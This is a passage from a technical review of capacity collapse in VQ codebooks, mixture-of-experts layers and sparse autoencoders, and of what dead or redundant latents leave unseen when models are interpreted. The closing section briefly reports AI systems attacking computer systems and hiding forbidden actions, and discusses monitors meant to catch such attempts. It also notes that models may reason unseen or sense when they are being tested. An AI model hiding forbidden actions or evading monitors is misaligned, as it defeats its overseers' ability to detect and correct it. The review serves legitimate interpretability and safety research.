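| 16,384 | No | 8.4% | 4 | 2.21 |
| 16,384 | Yes | 100% | 19 | 2.51 |
| 65,536 | Yes | 99.7% | 21 | 2.63 |

With 4,096 codes, the extra directions didn't improve PESQ. Zhao and colleagues say that four dimensions are enough for a codebook of that size. With 8,192 or 16,384 codes, warm-up raised both utilization and effective dimension, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The warm-up runs at these larger sizes also used a lower threshold for replacing codes, and each setting had only one random seed.

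A higher effective dimension is therefore not a goal in itself. With 16,384 codes, VQGAN had an rFID of 51.4 after 5,000 steps of warm-up, when its effective dimension was 7. Raising the effective dimension to 17 improved rFID by less than 2%. *Dimensional Collapse in VQVAEs* found that forcing a model to use more dimensions can make it worse. The paper instead splits the encoder's output into several low-dimensional parts and quantizes each one separately.

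Zhao and colleagues recommend ending the warm-up once the effective dimension levels off, which took about 20,000 steps for VQGAN. They also calculated how many directions were above the water level at the end of each warm-up. This number exceeded the final codebook's effective dimension in all 24 settings they tried, so it works as an upper limit.

### Experts with balanced loads and tiny weights

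Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) found a failure that was even harder to detect, in a language model with about 60 billion parameters. Each of its 31 MoE layers has a shared expert and 768 routed experts, eight of which run on each token. A balancing bias kept the loads even. Training and validation losses fell normally, and the load figures eventually looked healthy.

But in the lower layers, the norm of the routed experts' weights first grew, then shrank to less than a tenth of its starting value. When Jin and colleagues masked all the routed experts in an affected layer, the model barely got worse. None of these experts was dead by the usual definition, because they all received tokens.

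The experts in this model multiply the results of two weight matrices together and pass the product through a third. If all three matrices shrink to a tenth of their size, the output shrinks to roughly a thousandth. The gradient on each matrix also depends on the size of the other two, so shrinking all three weakens the gradients that could make them grow again.

The optimizer, AdamW, helps explain why the weights shrink. Leaving out some corrections early in training, it updates each weight $\theta$ by

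$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon}+\omega\,\theta\right)$$

Here $m$ and $v$ are running averages of the gradient and its square, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\omega$ is the weight decay. Dividing by $\sqrt v$ normally makes the step about the same size whether gradients are large or small. The constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero.

For the experts in the lower layers, $\sqrt v$ can be far below $10^{-8}$. If the gradient is steady at $10^{-10}$, the first term is only about 1% of its normal size. Weight decay doesn't depend on the gradient, so it keeps shrinking the weights at the full rate. For example, with the decay of 0.1 used in these runs and a constant learning rate of 0.0003, an otherwise untrained weight would shrink to a tenth of its size in about 77,000 steps, and the baseline run lasted 90,000.

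Ahrac and colleagues note that momentum and weight decay in AdamW can change a unit's parameters even when their current gradient is zero. An unused expert can therefore get worse instead of staying the same.

### Why larger weights did not make the experts useful

Jin and colleagues kept the norms healthy by lowering $\epsilon$ to $10^{-12}$. Switching to Muon, an optimizer that rescales whole matrices instead of individual weights, had a similar effect. They estimate that, for experts of this shape, Muon's usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-7}$ acts like an $\epsilon$ of about $10^{-11}$ in AdamW. *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also recommends a smaller $\epsilon$ for experts as models get wider and deeper.

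Downstream performance did not improve correspondingly, probably because a very small $\epsilon$ turns even a faint, noisy gradient into a step of normal size. The weights can then stay large without encoding anything that later layers need.

According to Jin and colleagues, the problem arises in the first few thousand steps. If later layers learn to work without an early layer's experts, those experts lose most of their training signal and have great difficulty recovering. The remedy is a temporary auxiliary loss that trains the first MoE layer to predict the next token directly through the model's output layer. Later layers can't reduce this loss, so the first layer's experts have to learn something useful. Once later layers rely on them, the main loss is enough to keep them useful.

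In a model with 180 billion parameters, the auxiliary loss was active for 4,000 of 135,000 steps. It prevented the collapse, improved validation loss and load balance, and raised scores by 2.8 points on MMLU and 4.8 points on the harder MMLU-Pro. These gains are good evidence for the method, but they don't prove that the rescued experts caused them, because the extra loss also trains the attention layers and the shared expert in the early part of the model. Masking the routed experts again would show how much the model depends on them.

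As in autoencoder warm-up, a short change early in training lets weak parts become useful before the rest of the model learns to work without them.

Jin and colleagues also report collapsed layers in three released models, MiMo-v2.5-pro, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-Max. In some layers of Kimi K3, the balancing bias overrides the router's top-ranked expert on more than 70% of tokens, and it occasionally promotes experts that the router ranks below 400th. Balanced loads in those layers are therefore weak evidence of which experts the router ranks highly.

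### Even counts can hide two different problems

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied models with about 50 billion parameters and 512 experts per layer, and distinguish two ways experts can fail. In *over-specialization*, a few experts dominate and the others learn little. In *under-specialization*, all experts get their share of tokens but respond to similar ones, which makes them nearly interchangeable. Early layers were more prone to under-specialization and later layers to over-specialization. This fits the early-layer collapse that Jin and colleagues found, but the two teams overlap, so it isn't independent confirmation.

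One sign of under-specialization is a small gap between the router's highest and lowest scores among the eight selected experts, which means the router doesn't strongly favor any of them. Experts can be under-specialized even when their weights differ, because they start with different random weights and can remain different without learning different functions. *Geometric Regularization in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also describes a disconnect between the geometry of experts' weights and that of their activations.

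Comparing the experts' outputs is more informative. *SimSMoE* (Do, Le and Tran, 2024) does this with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely the pattern of similarities between inputs matches across two experts' outputs. A score of 1 means a complete match. In models with up to 134 million parameters, penalizing high CKA lowered bits per character by only 0.01 to 0.03, from baselines between 1.10 and 1.27.

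The balancing loss may contribute to the overlap. *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (2025) argues that spreading tokens more evenly can make experts less distinct, which is most likely when the loss enforces balance over only a few texts.

Li and colleagues apply the MaxVio formula to the total gate weight each expert receives, to find imbalances that token counts miss. Suppose half of all tokens go to experts A and B with gates of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other half go to C and D with the same gates. Every expert has 25% of the routed slots, so the ordinary MaxVio is 0. But A and C each have 45% of the weight, so the weighted MaxVio is 0.8.

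The weighted version is better at finding dominant experts than redundant ones. If eight interchangeable experts are nearly tied, their gates are nearly equal and both versions of MaxVio are low. The weighted version could also miss the collapse that Jin and colleagues found, because an expert with a normal gate can have a tiny output. Multiplying each gate by the length of the expert's output would fix this second problem.

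Li and colleagues also warn against treating the *router z-loss* as a balancing tool. This loss penalizes large router scores and was originally a fix for numerical instability. With a high coefficient, it caused severe expert collapse in the last layer but happened to help the first layers. A single setting for the whole model can therefore improve some layers and damage others.

### Live latents that repeat each other

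SAEs can also waste latents that are in regular use. The clearest example is the Switch SAE, which saves computation by dividing its dictionary among several experts and sending each activation vector to only one of them. If a concept occurs in vectors that go to different experts, each of those experts needs its own latent for it. The copies can all be live and evenly used even though they represent the same concept.

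In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared a Switch SAE with an ordinary TopK SAE on GPT-2. The Switch SAE had 24,576 latents in 32 experts and the TopK SAE had 768, so both used about the same computation per input. Despite having 32 times as many latents, the Switch SAE did not reconstruct the activations any better. Xu and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, which they measure as the share of latents whose direction has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another latent's.

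Their version runs at least two experts on each input and selects the highest-scoring latents from all of them together. It also amplifies the differences between the encoder rows within each expert. Compared with earlier SAEs of this kind, it reduced redundancy by 99% and reconstruction error by 24%. Running more than two experts brought little improvement, so most of the benefit came from using two experts per input instead of one.

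This evidence comes from divided dictionaries. Ordinary SAEs probably have less duplication because every latent is available for every input. The 0.9 threshold is also a rough test, because two latents with almost the same direction can be active in different contexts, and two with different directions can split a single concept.

### Tests of real capacity

| Test | What it can find | What can make it misleading |
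|---|---|---|
| Masking units | Units that the rest of the model doesn't need | Duplicates can cover for each other |
| Effective dimension | Units that vary along only a few directions | Dead units with random values can raise it |
| Load weighted by gate and output length | Units that are often selected but contribute little | Later layers may ignore a large output |
| Loss as units are added | Extra units that bring no improvement | Larger models may need more training |

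Masking units is the most direct test of whether a trained model depends on them, and the usual statistics are a poor substitute. In *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), Engmann, Adriano and Giese tested four such statistics in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite: how often an expert runs, the size of its activations, how much that size varies, and its average gate. At 200 token positions in each of five layers per model, they removed the active expert that ranked highest on a statistic and, separately, the one that ranked lowest. None of the statistics reliably predicted which removal would hurt the model's prediction more.

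Engmann and colleagues also removed several of OLMoE's eight active experts at once. In the layers they tested among the first ten, removing seven raised the loss by at most 0.083 on average. In the last layer, removing two raised it by 0.155 and removing seven by 0.431. They conclude that the earlier layers are so redundant that almost any rule for choosing experts to remove looks harmless. But a rise of 0.083 on every token would increase perplexity by almost 9%, far more than the 0.6% reduction that Wang and colleagues got in a smaller model by using a balancing bias instead of a balancing loss. The experts in the earlier layers are less important than those in the last layer, but not necessarily useless.

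Some individual experts are very important. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing three experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 in each layer, greatly increased perplexity. Other experts may be redundant. If two are identical, removing either may have no effect, but removing both would do serious damage. Masking units one at a time would miss this, so researchers should also mask them in groups.

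Effective dimension can overstate capacity if it includes unused units. Without the commitment loss, a standard VQGAN used only 0.3% of its 16,384 codes, yet the codebook's effective dimension was 253 because the unused codes had kept their random starting values. Measuring only the codes in use, weighted by how often each is used, would avoid this error.

Adding units and measuring the loss takes the most compute of these tests, but it can reveal wasted capacity even when nobody knows the cause, as it did for the standard VQGAN and the Switch SAE. The loss may also stop improving because the data contains little more to represent, or because the larger model needs more training, as Zheng and Li found for codebooks with many groups.

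## What collapse leaves unseen when a model is interpreted

Researchers who interpret a model through a sparse dictionary see only what the dictionary's live latents capture. *Coverage* is the portion of what the model represents that live, interpretable latents capture. Dead latents reduce coverage, but a dictionary with no dead latents can still have poor coverage.

The simplest way to estimate how many concepts a dictionary covers is to count its live latents. Simon and colleagues point out that if 70% of a dictionary's 32,000 latents are dead, it has latents for at most about 9,600 concepts. The real number is probably lower, because several live latents can respond to the same concept and others to nothing a person would recognize.

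The number of dead latents doesn't show which concepts are missing. Many dead latents never represented anything, so 22,400 dead latents don't correspond to 22,400 lost concepts. Only the live latents reconstruct the activations, so rare concepts may have no latent, each live latent may mix several concepts, or both.

### Four measures of coverage

Nobody has a list of everything a language model represents, so researchers can only measure coverage indirectly.

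| Measure | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Live latents | Latents that fire in a stated window | Duplicates and uninterpretable latents |
| Variance explained | Share of the activations' variance that the SAE reproduces | Concepts with rare or small activations |
| Known concepts recovered | Listed concepts that some latent detects well | Anything not on the list |
| Behavior preserved | How well the model works with reconstructed activations | Concepts that matter on few inputs |

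All three of Anthropic's 2024 dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance, with fewer than 300 latents active per token on average, according to Templeton and colleagues. Explained variance doesn't measure how many of a model's concepts a dictionary captures. In the genome model Evo1, four directions account for 99% of the variance, so a dictionary could explain 99% of it and miss everything in the other 4,092 directions.

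The usual score for preserved behavior is the "loss recovered". It compares the model's normal loss with its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations at one layer, and with its loss when zeros replace them:

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{model}}}$$

Replacing activations with zeros raises the loss so much that even a mediocre reconstruction scores well. If the loss is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the SAE and 12 with zeros, the SAE recovers 98% of the loss.

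*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) argued that such scores understate how much an SAE leaves out, because the last small improvements in a model's loss take most of its training compute. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually made a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. In the example above, suppose that no model can get below a loss of 1.7, and that the excess over 1.7 is proportional to compute to the power −0.15. Raising the excess from 0.3 to 0.5 is then equivalent to training with about 3% of the compute.

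Gao and colleagues made the same kind of conversion for their dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4. The dictionary recovered 98.2% of the loss, but the remaining increase in loss was equivalent to cutting GPT-4's pretraining compute to 10%. These conversions are rough because the right scaling curve for a given model is hard to find.

Even a perfect conversion would reveal little about rare concepts, because the loss is an average over text. If a missing concept adds 5 to the loss on one token in a million, the average rises by only 0.000005.

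### Dead latents and lost concepts in a protein model

The most direct evidence that dead latents cost a dictionary real concepts comes from the protein model ESM3. Biologists have already labeled many proteins, so there is a list to check a dictionary against. Simon and colleagues took 187 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database. For each concept, they looked for a latent in ESM3's layer 24 that predicted it with an F1 score above 0.7. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of a detector's positive results that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of the concept's occurrences that it finds:

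$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Centering the activations, which prevents most deaths on ESM3, had a much larger effect than adding latents:

| Latents in the dictionary | Concepts found, not centered | Concepts found, centered |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest centered dictionary found 27 more concepts than an uncentered one four times its size. The number of live latents probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If 75% of the uncentered dictionary's 8,192 latents were dead, as in the other uncentered run on this layer, about 2,050 would be live, almost exactly the maximum possible for the smallest centered dictionary. The uncentered dictionary therefore seems to have had many dead latents, and its live ones seem to have been worse detectors.

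A test on artificial data gave a similar result. With a large offset, the average similarity between each true direction and its closest latent was 0.38 without centering and 0.97 with it.

Another result from ESM3 shows that a count of dead latents can be misleading. Rescaling each activation vector with LayerNorm, a common preprocessing step, cut the share of dead latents to about 20%, but the SAE found fewer concepts than the uncentered baseline.

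The list of concepts also favors SAEs. Swiss-Prot provided 833 concepts, and Simon and colleagues kept the 187 that had already reached an F1 above 0.3 in work on ESM2, a related model. The best dictionary still missed 60 of them and would probably have found a smaller share of the full list.

### Rare concepts and weak ones

Rare concepts are the most likely to lack their own latent. Among the chemical elements, cities, animals and foods that Templeton and colleagues checked, a concept needed a frequency of nearly one over the number of live latents to have a 50% chance of having one.

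This rule gives a rough idea of which concepts a dictionary misses because of its dead latents. Anthropic's largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents out of 34 million, so the even-chance point was a little below one occurrence in 12 million. If every latent had been live, it would have been a little below one in 34 million. The missing concepts would then mostly have frequencies between those two values. But this assumes that the extra latents would have gone to the next-rarest concepts instead of dividing common ones more finely.

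Frequency is also only part of the explanation. *Broken Latents*, a series of experiments with very small SAEs, gave an SAE with 5 latents a choice of 20 independent features, all at right angles to each other. Leaving out a feature that occurs with probability $p$ and has size $m$ adds roughly

$$p\,m^2$$

to the average squared error. An SAE should therefore keep the five features with the largest values of $pm^2$, and it did. The most common feature occurred in 30% of samples but had a size of only 1, so leaving it out cost just 0.3. The SAE ignored it and kept rarer features with sizes from 12 to 16.

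A concept that a language model uses often but represents with a small activation could be missing for the same reason. This would matter for safety if, for example, a model's awareness that someone was testing it had only a small effect on its activations. A useful follow-up to Anthropic's result would compare concepts that occur equally often but differ in activation size.

### A test in which the true features are known

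*SynthSAEBench* needs no list of concepts because it generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features, each a direction in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 of them belong to hierarchies in which a child can be active only when its parent is. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, so at most a quarter of the features can have a latent of their own. *SynthSAEBench* makes the SAE this small on purpose, on the expectation that any dictionary for a language model will have fewer latents than the model has features.

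The best SAEs had an average F1 of about 0.88 when each latent was scored on how well it detected the true feature closest to it in direction. Logistic regression, a simple classifier trained on the correct labels, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained information that the SAEs failed to separate cleanly. Nonlinear concepts can't explain this gap, because every feature in the benchmark is a direction by design.

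The F1 figure is an average over latents, so a feature with no latent doesn't lower it. The benchmark's uniqueness score is a better guide to coverage. It is the number of different features that the latents match, divided by the number of latents. An SAE with a uniqueness of 80% would have a latent for only 20% of the 16,384 features, however accurate those latents were.

The SAEs also ranked differently on the usual measures. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to best fit the remaining error, had no dead latents and explained the most variance, but were poor at recovering the true features. Packing the features into fewer dimensions made these SAEs explain even more variance but recover the features less well. Matryoshka SAEs, which must reconstruct the input with the first 128 latents alone, then the first 512 and so on, had the best F1 despite explaining little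 variance. They also had the most dead latents when few latents could be active at once.

The "dead" latents that still fired occasionally can't have been good detectors of rare features. The rarest feature in the benchmark occurs about once in 2,000 samples, so a good detector for it would have fired about 500 times in the million samples used to count dead latents. The benchmark's creators suggest that training had settled on a poor solution.

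In a language model, the same observation would be ambiguous. A latent that fires once in 10 million tokens could be broken, or it could accurately detect a concept that rare. The benchmark can't help distinguish these cases, since none of its features are nearly as rare as those that large dictionaries miss.

### What live latents can still miss

**Absorption.** Some concepts imply others, as "dog" implies "animal". Suppose both concepts have size 1 and their directions are at right angles. An SAE with a separate latent for each activates both latents on a dog, and its sparsity penalty is 2. If the "dog" latent instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct the dog equally well on its own, with a penalty of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. Training therefore favors an "animal" latent that fires on every animal except dogs.

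This is *feature absorption*. If 40% of the animals in a text are dogs, the "animal" latent misses 40% of the animals, although it looks like a good detector on the examples where it fires. *Broken Latents* describes this pattern in an SAE with four latents and four features, so absorption occurs even when every feature could have its own latent.

Feature absorption also occurs in real models. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect words starting with S but didn't fire on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead.

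Forcing the encoder and decoder to be identical solved the problem in the toy setting, but only when there were enough latents for all the features. With 5 latents and 20 features, two latents each mixed in part of a third feature that always accompanied theirs. Dictionaries for language models probably also have fewer latents than features, and SAEs with this constraint trained on Gemma 2 2B still seemed to have the problem.

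The part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct has structure, so readers can't safely ignore it as they could random noise. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear function of the original activations could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same passages as smaller ones. Some of the error probably consists of features that the dictionaries hadn't learned, and some may have a form that no set of single directions can capture.

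The reconstruction error also affects the model's behavior more than the size of the error suggests. In a 2024 test on GPT-2, Gurnee found that replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction changed the next-token predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as moving the activations the same distance in a random direction.

Two SAEs trained on the same data can find different latents because they started from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for one layer of Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs depended on the seed more than ReLU SAEs did.

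Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two random catches, and the same calculation can roughly estimate how much a single dictionary misses. If two dictionaries each hold $n$ latents and share a fraction $s$ of them, the estimated total is $n/s$. Here $n$ is 131,000 and $s$ is 0.3, which gives a total of about 440,000, so one dictionary would contain less than a third of the latents that could be found.

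This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Training finds common concepts more reliably than rare ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. But the two dictionaries might also divide the same information differently, in which case many of the unshared latents aren't new concepts and the estimate is too high. Paulo and Belrose lean toward the second explanation, and treat an SAE's latents as a useful way to break down activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

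### Do revived latents find new concepts?

*Broken Latents* describes SAEs with eight latents trained on data with four independent features, so a perfect dictionary would use four latents and leave the other four dead. An SAE with identical encoder and decoder weights did this. An ordinary SAE left only two latents dead. Of the other six, two were duplicates, and one represented a pair of features occurring together. When that pair occurred, the combined latent fired and the separate ones didn't.

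The ordinary SAE scored better on the usual measure, the share of dead latents (25% instead of 50%), but it was worse for interpretation because anyone looking for one of the paired features would miss some of its occurrences.

A language model should contain something new for revived latents to represent, but whether they represent it seems to depend on how researchers revive them. On ESM3, centering removed an obstacle unrelated to the concepts, and the dictionary captured many more of them. LayerNorm also revived latents, but the dictionary captured fewer concepts. A quota can make a latent fire even when nothing in the batch matches it.

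Enlarging a dictionary also has mixed effects. Anthropic's larger dictionaries gained latents for rarer concepts, but they added more for San Francisco, which already had one. A paper that reports a fix for dead latents should therefore report how many known concepts, including rare ones, the dictionary had latents for before and after the fix.

### Codes and experts as units to read

SAE latents are not part of the model they describe. If a latent dies, the model works exactly as before, and the only loss is that the reader can't see something the model still uses. The decoder in a VQ model receives only the chosen codes, so it loses any concept they don't carry, and a collapsed codebook makes the model itself worse.

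Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) applied this idea to language models in *Codebook Features*. They fine-tuned models with up to 410 million parameters so that the activations at each layer had to be sums of a few codes from a large codebook. Performance fell only modestly. Individual codes responded to concepts such as negation and days of the week, and activating the codes for a topic made the model write about it. This method leaves no reconstruction error that could carry information the codes miss, but a person still has to work out what each code means, and a concept can be spread over several codes.

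Experts are harder to interpret, partly because the residual stream also carries each token's vector around the expert layer, so studying the experts reveals only what that layer adds. Whole experts are also very coarse units. The same few experts may dominate across many subjects, and an expert that receives a normal share of tokens can have almost no effect on the output.

Experts might still make the representations inside them easier to read. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. An ordinary network kept all 20 dimensions together, while the MoE versions divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts. With more experts, each dimension represented fewer features on average, so there was less superposition.

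The ordinary network had a lower error, by about 0.03 to 0.08, because superposition let it represent more features in total. The MoE versions tended to represent only about one feature per dimension. A reader would find these experts cleaner partly because they represented fewer features. The gap in error narrowed as the number of experts grew, but these networks are too small to establish whether large language models face the same tradeoff.

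*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) changes where experts write their output. In a standard MoE layer, the selected experts all add to the same coordinates of the token's vector. The paper's design, MoWE, has 768 small experts. Each reads the whole vector but writes to only one coordinate, and the router selects 38 per token.

A language model tested how readable the coordinates were by describing each one from passages where it was strongly active, then checking the description against new passages. The score is higher when a description fits its own coordinate better than it fits others.

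| Model | Readability of its own coordinates | Readability of an SAE trained on it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.375 | 0.489 | 2.452 |
| Standard MoE | 0.268 | Not reported | 2.22 |
| MoWE | 0.523 | 0.556 | 2.417 |

MoWE's own coordinates were slightly more readable than an SAE's latents for the ordinary network. But MoWE's perplexity was about 22% higher than that of the standard MoE, which had a third more parameters and used 3.3% more computation per token. Mankash and colleagues measured readability on one trained model of each type.

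Readable coordinates can also be useful. One test used 15 coordinates to detect hazardous requests and changed seven others to make the model begin a refusal. The model began a refusal on 99 of 100 hazardous requests and 9 of 100 harmless ones. The same method produced only two refusals with the ordinary network, both on hazardous requests.

These scores measure whether the units are readable, which is only half of coverage. With 768 coordinates per layer, most rare concepts can't have their own. An expert that dies in this design leaves its coordinate at zero in every update from that layer. Readers could easily notice this, but the model would have one fewer usable coordinate.

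Another possibility is that people interpreting a model don't need special units. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons in modern networks are understandable as they are. In image models, improvements to the architecture made 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret, compared with almost none in an older model.

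In one of Goodfire's tests on language models, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in MoE layers raised the loss by only 2.9%, according to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026). Bushnaq's objection applies here too. If the model's loss was 2.0, a 2.9% rise is equivalent to training with about 31% of the compute, on the same illustrative scaling curve as before. An average over ordinary text also can't show whether the weak activations matter on unusual inputs.

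### What a missing latent shows

A concept missing from a dictionary may still be present in the model. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary.

The choice of units can make a concept almost invisible. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, the best single neuron in the forecasting model GraphCast detected tropical cyclones with an F1 of 0.01, while an SAE latent built from the same layer's activations reached 0.48. Strengthening or weakening that latent made the model forecast stronger or weaker storms, so the layer contained information about cyclones that the model could use. Someone who checked only individual neurons could have concluded that the layer didn't represent cyclones.

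A missing latent is still some evidence, and its strength depends on how many concepts of that kind the dictionary normally finds. Suppose a biologist thinks there is a 50% chance that ESM3 represents a certain concept, and a dictionary has no latent for it. If the dictionary finds a fraction $c$ of the concepts that ESM3 represents, and never finds one that ESM3 doesn't represent, the chance becomes

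$$\frac{0.5\,(1-c)}{0.5\,(1-c)+0.5}=\frac{1-c}{2-c}$$

The best centered dictionary found 127 of the 187 concepts, so $c$ is about 0.68 and the chance falls to 24%. For the smallest uncentered dictionary, $c$ is about 0.33 and the chance falls only to 40%. For a concept much rarer than the ones on the list, $c$ could be near zero, and the biologist could then infer almost nothing from the missing latent.

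A latent that is present can also mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming latents after the examples that activate them most strongly. It argues that most of the text that activates the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues warn that a latent for lying doesn't show that a model lies, since a model can represent lies without telling any. For the same reason, failing to find such a latent is poor evidence that a model is honest.

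Other methods can look for a concept directly. Researchers with labeled examples can train a classifier on the activations, as *SynthSAEBench* did with logistic regression. This can show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The *Jacobian lens*, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improve on in *Circuits Updates*, needs no dictionary. It averages the derivatives of a model's later computation over many text positions to get one linear map per layer, which is used to read out concepts as tokens. Dead latents can't affect it, but it could miss a concept that no token expresses well.

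### The shift away from complete explanations

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-term goal of explaining everything in a model. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes the earlier agenda as breaking networks into interpretable components and working out how they interact. Over the previous year, the team had put more effort into research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

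Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but most of Lindsey's reasons for the change concern what safety work now needs. Newer models can reason more without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were representing when they did so. None of these reasons is evidence that dead latents prompted the change.

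A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress on them. Smith and colleagues on that team had already reported that SAEs did worse than simple linear classifiers at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

These narrower goals make coverage easier to test. A monitor for attempts to hide forbidden actions doesn't need to represent every city or chemical element, and researchers can measure how many known attempts it catches. But catching most known attempts doesn't show that the monitor would catch a new kind. Although Anthropic already uses monitors in production that translate a model's internal activity into text, Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.
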